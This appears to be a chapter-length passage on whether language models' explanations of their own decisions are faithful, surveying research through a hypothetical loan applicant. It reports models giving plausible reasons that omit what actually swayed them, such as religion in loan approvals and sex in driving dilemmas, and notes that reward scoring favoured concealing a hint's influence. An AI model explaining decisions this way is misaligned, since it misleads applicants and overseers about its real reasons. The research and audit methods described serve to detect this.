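Ruth's application wouldn't contain a planted hint, but it might contain other details that affect the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such details in seven language models' decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They had another model read a few sample applications and suggest what might matter, such as the applicant's sex, religion or tone. For each suggestion, that model wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that detail. The researchers reported a detail if it shifted decisions more than chance could explain and the deciding model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

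Two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which amounts to about 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed.

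Either letter would have seemed reasonable on its own. The debt ratio was accurate and relevant, and it may well have contributed to both decisions, but it can't explain why they differed. A refused applicant with such a letter would have no reason to suspect that religion had played a part.

Two versions of Google's Gemma approved applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English at rates 3 to 5 percentage points higher. Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it typically added that they were irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such a denial as a mention, so their method would miss a false denial.

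The effects were small, so for most applicants these details made no difference and an explanation that left them out was not misleading. The rewritten applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed details. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular details, their method detected 85% of these preferences. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

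In the loan decisions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned influences as a related model without reasoning training. This conflicts with Chua and Evans' finding that reasoning models more often mention what influenced their answers. Perhaps a reasoning model is more likely to discuss a professor's opinion because, unlike a pronoun in a loan application, it looks like evidence about the answer.

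### People also invent reasons

Psychologists had found similar gaps in people's explanations long before. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own minds.

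In a 2005 study of what psychologists call choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the substitutions. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the substituted photograph had, such as earrings.

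In a comparable experiment, Chua and Evans inserted an answer that a language model wouldn't normally give into the model's side of the conversation, then asked it to reconsider. When the inserted answer influenced the outcome, the three reasoning models acknowledged this 0%, 6% and 10% of the time, and the ordinary models never did.

A loan officer, like a program, can therefore give false reasons for refusing Ruth a loan without meaning to deceive. But that doesn't make the program's account any more reliable, or show that people and language models go wrong for the same reasons.

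### Evidence of some self-knowledge

Other experiments suggest that models' reports about themselves have some basis. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even though the second had been trained on records of the same behaviour. The first model seems to have had information about itself that the second lacked. But a model could predict its answer simply by working it out, so accurate prediction doesn't show that it can explain the answer.

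In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can access its earlier activations. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked about it, and the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added activations representing bread while the model processed the text before the word. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both versions, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write "bread". This is evidence that a model asked about an earlier answer can use more than the text of the conversation.

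Lindsey calls this ability "highly unreliable." In another experiment, he added activations for a particular concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and only when he added the activations at the right strength and in the right place in the network. He also warns that models may make up any further details they give about what they noticed.

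Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Under the best conditions, Alibaba's Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time, but it never named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without knowing what, and then guess a common, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The detection rate also needs some caution, because an injection can make a model more inclined to answer yes. In one setting, for example, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

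A model's denial is also weak evidence, because a model can deny something that is detectable in its activations. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a smaller Qwen model normally denied that a concept had been injected, although signs of the injection were visible inside the network. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. They also report that its guesses carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection makes its own concept more likely to appear in the output, whether or not the model has recognised it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models detected about 50% more injections after researchers removed their tendency to refuse requests.

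*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) came closer than the experiment with an injected thought about bread to testing whether a model can report its reasons for a decision such as refusing a loan. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character had random preferences about five attributes, so Macbeth might dislike high ceilings. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, and compared the answers with weights calculated from thousands of the models' actual choices.

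The correlation between the reported and true weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions that hadn't learned the preferences scored close to zero, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Still, a correlation of about 0.5 means the reports accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true weights.

The experiment tested global explanations, not local ones. A model that reports how much weight it generally gives to quiet surroundings hasn't explained why it rejected a particular flat, and a model that can report that it usually penalises debt may be unable to identify what led it to refuse Ruth. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim to have shown introspection. The models may have learned to describe their preferences correctly as a result of learning the preferences, without introspecting.

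### Training models to report better

Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models 50 examples of accurate reports and tested them on characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for choices based on preferences the researchers hadn't taught the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. On this narrow task, the trained models came close to the highest correlation found in people, which is about 0.80.

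In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to mention what influenced a particular answer. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model, asked why, answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the researchers insert the word "secretly" and the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The researchers rewarded the model during training whenever its explanation followed this rule.

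Each model's score was the correlation between whether the inserted text changed its answer and whether its explanation mentioned that text. The score rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. If the text changed the answer in half the cases, a model could reach 0.66 by mentioning the text in 83% of those cases and 17% of the others. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions.

The training carried over much less well to new kinds of influence. The inserted text was either neutral words or phrases suggesting what the user believed. Training on neutral words made one model somewhat better at admitting the influence of users' opinions but didn't help the other, and training on users' opinions didn't help with neutral words. A bank therefore couldn't assume that a model trained to admit the influence of a stray word would also admit the influence of a postcode.

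Cheah and colleagues also used ordinary training on correct examples to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion would change their decision. The models became fairly good at this, with a correlation above 0.66, but still rarely mentioned the insertion when they explained their answers. A model can therefore have usable information about what influences it and leave that information out of its explanations, so a bank that only teaches a model to detect influences may not get more faithful letters.

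### Which demands for reasons invite confabulation

An explanation written after a decision can't have influenced it, but it is harder to establish whether late explanations are also less accurate. The models Chua and Evans tested were much worse at acknowledging the influence of an answer planted in their own side of the conversation than that of a professor's opinion, and the models Young tested were least likely to acknowledge a supposed earlier answer. Both results suggest that models are poor at recognising the influence of what they appear to have said already. But neither study compared explanations given before and after the same decision, so neither shows that timing caused the difference. Lindsey's "bread" experiment shows that some information is still available when a model is questioned afterwards.

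Rewards used in training are a more likely cause, though part of the argument is still conjecture. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores responses roughly as people would. Chua and Evans had no access to developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score responses. It strongly preferred responses that concealed the influence of a hint to those that admitted it. An admission such as "I should respect the professor's choice" makes an answer less convincing. Training models to write convincingly therefore plausibly discourages candour, but Chua and Evans didn't train a model to test this. Cheah and colleagues showed that rewarding disclosure produces more of it, at least in small models and for the kinds of influence used in training.

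The evidence is most limited on whether a model needs explicit permission to say "I don't know". Anthropic found that Claude normally declines to name the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize. When the researchers switched on the activations that mark a familiar name, Claude made up an answer, saying that he plays chess. But that experiment tested factual recall rather than the model's account of its own reasons. Qwen's "apple" guesses look similar, but the question allowed Qwen to report an injection without naming it. None of these studies compared self-explanations with and without an explicit option to admit ignorance. Offering that option is easy and sensible, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest that a model might then claim not to know something that its activations do register.

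A bank that insists on using a language model for loans should therefore have it reason before it decides, keep the whole chain of thought, and let it say when it can't identify a reason. But these precautions would not have revealed that religion influenced Claude's loan decisions. The researchers discovered this only by changing one sentence and running the applications again.

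## Measuring whether a self-explanation is faithful

A bank can also use altered applications to test an explanation. If the explanation gives the real reason for a decision, it should help a reader predict what the model will decide in similar cases. Suppose the model refuses Ruth's application, and its explanation is that her debts are too high. A reader would then expect it to approve an applicant with the same income but only £2,000 of debt, and to refuse one with the same finances as Ruth but a different postcode. If the model approves the second applicant, the explanation has misled the reader.

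Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues built a measurement on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Unlike tests that plant a hint, their measurement doesn't depend on the model falling for a trick, which newer models do less often.

### Guessing with and without the explanation

The researchers gave a language model a description of a person and asked it to make a yes-or-no prediction and explain it. One question was whether a young married woman in an entry-level research job, earning less than $3,000 a month, was likely to leave her employer soon. The model answered no. It explained that low pay might push her to leave, but that being married, having a short commute and not working overtime made this less likely.

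The researchers then took another person from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects, in this case a man with a higher degree. They gave a second language model, called the predictor, both descriptions and the first model's answer about the woman. The predictor guessed what the first model would answer about the man, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answered the question about the man, which showed whether the guesses were right.

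Taking neighbouring cases from existing data avoids testing the model on people who couldn't exist. An earlier method, which changes one fact at a time, changed a breast cancer patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but still listed her as having gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about such a patient is poor evidence of how it treats real patients.

The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. It is the share of the predictor's possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

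NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors guess 70% of the new cases correctly without the explanations and 79% with them. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% would also score 30%, because it also removes three-tenths of the mistakes. A score of 100% would mean that predictors guessed every case correctly with the explanations. Zero would mean that the explanations did not change accuracy, and a negative score would mean that they lowered it.

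### How much the explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The questions covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five language models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. These are the figures for five of the 18 models:

| Model | Correct guesses without explanations | Correct guesses with explanations | NSG | Cases in which all five predictors were wrong despite the explanation |
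|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, all of which are now old. Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior on average, so self-explanations are more than noise. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, bigger models were not consistently better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest.

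No explanation could have brought these scores to 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers calculated that a predictor that always knew a model's most common answer would score 78% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with the actual 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

NSG varied more by subject than by model. It averaged 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. On a separate set of written questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 9% and 3%. A bank therefore can't assume that an average from someone else's study applies to loans.

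A bank's work also differs from these tasks. Nearly all were yes-or-no questions about a short list of facts, while a loan file may contain letters and months of bank statements. The models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A bank that trained its model to write letters to customers that draw few complaints might be rewarding it for leaving out awkward reasons, and these results wouldn't show how faithful such letters are.

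For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the chains of thought did, perhaps because the explanations were about a fifth as long. A bank still has reason to keep the chains of thought, which may mention an influence that the shorter text leaves out. The models also rated their own confidence. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations improved predictors' accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with 3 points when it reported low confidence. A bank should therefore check the model's low-confidence explanations first.

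### Explanations that misled every predictor

An average can hide some very bad explanations. For the models whose rates the paper lists, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation in roughly 6% to 15% of cases. Some of those guesses may have been wrong without the explanation too. But if a bank sent 10,000 letters and 6% were this misleading, 600 customers would get a wrong idea of how the model treats people like them.

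One of these cases was a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. If it carried straight on, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that carrying on would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle against active harm, then abandoned it when the sexes were swapped.

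The explanation would have satisfied most readers, since it stated a recognisable moral principle and applied it correctly. Only the model's answer to the second question showed that the principle hadn't determined its choice. But each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal might have been chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the outcomes were equally bad. That may have been true, but the only way to find out would be to ask it the same question many times.

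A case about income is closer to Ruth's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a divorced black woman with the same job, hours and education. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both differed, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

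In the income questions, explanations were no more likely to mislead every predictor when the neighbour differed in race, sex or age, but they were more likely to do so when the neighbour differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and were not hiding prejudice. Even so, an applicant whose race did change the result could still be misled by an explanation that left it out.

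### Explanations borrowed from another model

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if its writer knew nothing about how the model reached its answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, for example using Claude's explanation in place of GPT-5's. The replacements helped the predictor nearly as much. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models, and by between 2 and 3 points for the other three families.

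Borrowed explanations therefore provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, and that share can't depend on self-knowledge. One likely reason is that predictors tend to expect too much change. When a model gave the same answer in both cases, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time. With an explanation, the figure fell to between 12% and 20%. Any good argument for the original answer might reduce this error, regardless of its source.

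The remaining 2 to 4 points are small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues see them as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Sonnet stressed that her pay was low for her age and education. When the researchers substituted an employee with longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors predicted each model's second answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's. But a model could give such a useful explanation without observing its own decision, because it may have stable opinions about what makes people leave that shape both its answers and its explanations.

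In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of privileged knowledge in a different kind of test. They trained each of two models, on the same kind of data, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The behaviour was also harder to explain, since it consisted of surprising responses to real users' requests. When the researchers trained models to explain such responses, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools for reading a model's activations didn't help predictors, although all three had helped researchers uncover behaviour deliberately trained into a model.

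A bank can conclude from a good NSG score that the model's explanations are informative on average, but not that the model produced them by examining its own reasoning. A well-informed outsider could have written most of what makes them informative.

### Who does the guessing

The score also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors in the study were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations, and explanations added about 5 points, an NSG of roughly 24%. The three weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 points, an NSG of about a third. A bank that used a weak predictor could make its explanations look more faithful than they are.

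People may gain much less from self-explanations than language models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 volunteers, who saw GPT-4's answers to general knowledge questions and predicted its answers to altered versions. Reading the explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Strong language models making similar predictions improved by about 15 points and weak ones by about 30, although these figures are not strictly comparable with the volunteers' because the language models could decline to guess.

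The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule that they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a detail misled them. An explanation of whether delivering mail is dangerous compared mail carriers with people in riskier jobs, and one volunteer wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The study was small, and the gain ranged from −2 to 6 points depending on how the researchers had altered the question. But the volunteers and a language model agreed on only about 60% of their yes-or-no guesses, so explanations that help a language model may not help a bank's customers.

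A language model can also guess well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how smaller programs would sort texts, for example by the writer's emotion. Given only the category names, the language models were right more than 70% of the time on several datasets, even though the researchers had chosen the texts so that the program was wrong about half of them. Explanations changed few of their guesses. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", an "explanation" that only gave the hidden names beat every real explanation method, although it revealed nothing about how the program worked.

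NSG partly corrects for this by subtracting what the predictor could guess without help. But a low score could still mean the predictor didn't use a good explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors, putting many of the model's mistakes in the test cases, and checking that an empty explanation that leaks the answer doesn't score best. They tested fairly small language models, and stronger ones might use explanations better.

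### Objections to testing by changing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that changing a model's input is a sound way to test self-explanations. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an edit may not be the cause of a changed answer. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer. Models may ignore the supplied facts and answer from general knowledge, and some still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. The edited text may also read unnaturally or contain patterns that affect the answer.

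The points about randomness and commas are good reasons not to rely on a single comparison, but weaker reasons to give up on testing, because a bank can measure both effects. It can run the same application many times to see how much the answer varies, and make a trivial edit to see how much that changes it. Mayne and colleagues reworded their prompts in three ways for one model, and its NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. Using real neighbouring cases also reduces the risk of unnatural text. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model cites a fact but gives the same answer without it, that counts against the explanation. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so a bank that wants to use self-explanations needs some way to check them.

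Two reasonable tests can also disagree. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with high debts and anyone from Ruth's postcode, and Ruth has high debts. The model's explanation for refusing her cites only the debts. One common test keeps the cited facts, removes everything else and checks whether the decision stays the same. The explanation passes this test because high debts are enough for a refusal. Another test removes the cited facts and checks whether the decision changes. The explanation fails this one because the model still refuses her for her postcode.

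Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They studied feature attributions and selected passages of text, but self-explanations have a similar problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two tests of written explanations disagreed on 48% of the explanations for one set of questions, close to the 50% expected if each test had passed half of them at random.

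Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine the test. If Ruth will use the letter to decide whether to pay off her debts, the bank should change the debts and see whether the model approves her. If a regulator wants to know whether postcodes affect lending, the bank should change the postcode, regardless of which factors the letter cites.

### A test a bank could run

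Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a model doesn't need an explanation to predict how it would respond to a different input, because they can change the input and run it again. In one example, the model Gemma 3 27B was asked what range of numbers a short program would produce, and it answered incorrectly in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two of the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This showed that the original names had misled the model, without anyone asking it for an explanation.

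NSG is most useful for comparing models or prompts before a bank chooses one. To check the reasons in its letters, the bank should change the applications directly:

1. **Set the pass marks before looking at any results.** The bank should choose a sample of past applications, including borderline ones and known mistakes, and list the facts it will change. It could adopt the limits that Karvonen and colleagues used, under which a change matters if it moves the rate of a response by at least 50 percentage points and doesn't if it moves the rate by 15 or less. Anything in between is unclear. A bank that chose the limits afterwards could choose ones that its model passes.

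2. **Run each application unchanged, about 30 times.** If the model refuses Ruth 28 times, there is a stable decision to explain. If it refuses her 17 times, her refusal was largely luck, and a letter that blames her debts is misleading even if debts count against her.

3. **Change the fact that the explanation cites.** The bank lowers Ruth's debts to £2,000 and leaves everything else alone. If approvals rise from 2 in 30 to 27 in 30, the explanation has passed. If they rise to 4 in 30, either the debts didn't matter or something else is also enough to refuse her. The bank can change other facts along with the debts to find out which, and in both cases it should not send the letter as it stands.

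4. **Change facts that the explanation doesn't cite.** These should include her sex and postcode, one at a time and then together. Changing her sex means changing names and pronouns as well as any box on the form. The bank should also make a harmless edit, such as rewording a sentence, for comparison. If a new postcode moves the approval rate by 55 points and the rewording moves it by 3, the explanation has left out something important.

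5. **Repeat the changes across many applications.** With 30 runs each, chance alone can produce a gap of 15 points when the model is evenly split, so tests on one person will miss small biases. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 applications with two different postcodes and the decision changes in 55 of them. If 30 of the changes favour one postcode and 25 the other, that is probably chance. If the split is 42 to 13, it almost certainly isn't.

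The last step can follow the method of Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked only at applications where the decision changed and compared the number of changes in each direction. The more facts they tested, the stronger the evidence they required for each. A bank that tests 20 facts and accepts a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm for each should expect about one false alarm, so it should accept only a 1 in 400 chance for each. Arcuschin and colleagues counted an explanation as citing a fact only if it gave the fact as a reason, so a letter that merely lists Ruth's postcode among her details wouldn't count.

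The bank should also count explanations citing a fact that made no difference to the decision. Otherwise a model could pass by listing everything on the form. The bank should report the results separately for each group of applicants and for refusals alone, because accurate letters to approved applicants could produce a good average even if the letters to refused applicants were misleading. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

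## What explanations do to the people who read them

A faithful explanation can still lead someone to the wrong decision. Suppose a loan officer reads that the model refused Ruth a loan because she owes £12,000. That is the model's real reason, and it sounds so sensible that the officer may not check whether she still owes the money. An explanation can also reassure people without telling them anything. Psychologists found this with people long before computer scientists tested it with software.

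### Empty reasons

In an experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a copying machine. When the researcher had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost as many as the 94% who agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. With 20 pages, only 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people examine a reason only when something prompts them to. Valerie Folkes, who partly repeated the experiment in 1985, argued that people pay more attention to reasons than this suggests.

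A refusal letter that says "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" gives an empty explanation, and US Regulation B does not accept it as a reason. Tests of empty explanations from software have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which a program that recommended healthy choices gained as much trust from an empty explanation as from a real one. In another study it describes, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

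Shymanski and his colleagues ran an experiment in which 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each practice case. One group also saw an empty explanation, such as "produces the most benefits" for claiming at 70, and another saw a useful one, such as that people who will live long should wait for higher monthly payments. In a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 for those who had seen none and 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones. But the two explanation groups were equally satisfied with the program, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have shown which explanations taught people anything. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that empty text also raised readers' confidence, although their readers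 were language models.

### More agreement, but not better judgement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people three kinds of task and an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the system's help, but explanations did not improve their performance further and made them more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

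In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed advice more often with the most detailed display than with the simplest one, whether the advice was right or wrong. The advice was right 75% of the time. With the simplest display, participants followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the most detailed display, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. They had become no better at telling good advice from bad, but their overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% because most of the advice was right. They would have scored 75% by following all of it.

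*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, AI advice with explanations helped only slightly more than AI advice alone. The added benefit tended to be larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ clearly in how much they helped.

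### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Those articles mostly tested charts and lists of factors. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, and such an argument may be more persuasive than a chart or list. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible people found answers to 100 everyday questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written an argument for and an argument against each answer. An argument in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.45 points, compared with ratings from an earlier study without arguments. An argument against lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point. For example, when the question was where someone without a car could listen to the radio in private, GPT-4o argued against the right answer, "bedroom", because many people share one.

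These questions tested common sense, in which everyone has some expertise. The arguments changed people's opinions but didn't usually make a wrong answer seem likely. Even with an argument in their favour, wrong answers averaged only about 2.8, just below the score for "plausible".

Ajwani and colleagues call this effect "adversarial helpfulness" in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024). They gave language models a question and a wrong answer and asked them to explain the answer. On a common-sense task, explanations from three commercial models made people more convinced of the wrong answers. A bank does something similar when it gives a language model a decision and asks for a letter explaining it.

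Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had 205 people rate their trust in 40 answers, each with an explanation written by a language model. When people said that their rating depended on the explanation, their trust averaged 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The most persuasive explanations had a neutral tone and cited sources or statistics.

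The near-equal scores probably exaggerate the effect. People who recognised a wrong answer would tend to credit their own knowledge, so the other group would consist mostly of people who couldn't tell it was wrong. The researchers had also removed the least trustworthy explanations before the experiment. Because every answer came with an explanation, the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added.

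Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a group that saw no explanations. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and paid them to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
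| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. That is a better result than their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Giving both sides seems the most promising approach, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven points. It may also have a drawback, because in the experiment by Palta and colleagues, seeing both arguments lowered people's ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points.

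Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments, which a different model wrote afterwards, but only 56.5% of the time for the answering model's own chains of thought. Readers' ratings are therefore a poor guide to which explanation is faithful.

Readers also tend to miss what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people a language model's reasoning about one moral situation and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of the passages with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the passages with no error. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors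 but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model.

When Claude left an applicant's religion out of its reasons for a loan decision, the remaining reasons made sense by themselves. An applicant would probably be even less likely to notice that omission than a missing step in an argument, which leaves a gap.

### When checking is easy

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested whether people over-rely on AI, meaning they follow its advice when it is wrong, partly because checking takes effort. Participants solved mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, easily understood explanations reduced over-reliance compared with the AI's answer alone, since following a marked path takes less work than finding one. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Paying people more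 for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that this is difficult for most tasks, whatever the explanation. Ruth's letter could be useful where it lists a debt of £12,000, which she can check against her card statement in a minute, but useless where it puts the chance of default for people like her at 16%, which she can't check.

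Later experiments broadly fit this account. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested people on logic questions from the US law school entrance exam, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5%. Those who saw explanations also followed more of the right answers, 89.2% against 62.5%. Explanations did not clearly improve results on visual puzzles, and in a separate study of 27 people they raised confidence but not accuracy. A written argument may be easier to check against a written question than against a pattern of shapes. The groups had only 20 people each, and even the group that benefited most left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

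Showing people the evidence can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies inspect the sources.

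### The loan officer and the borrower

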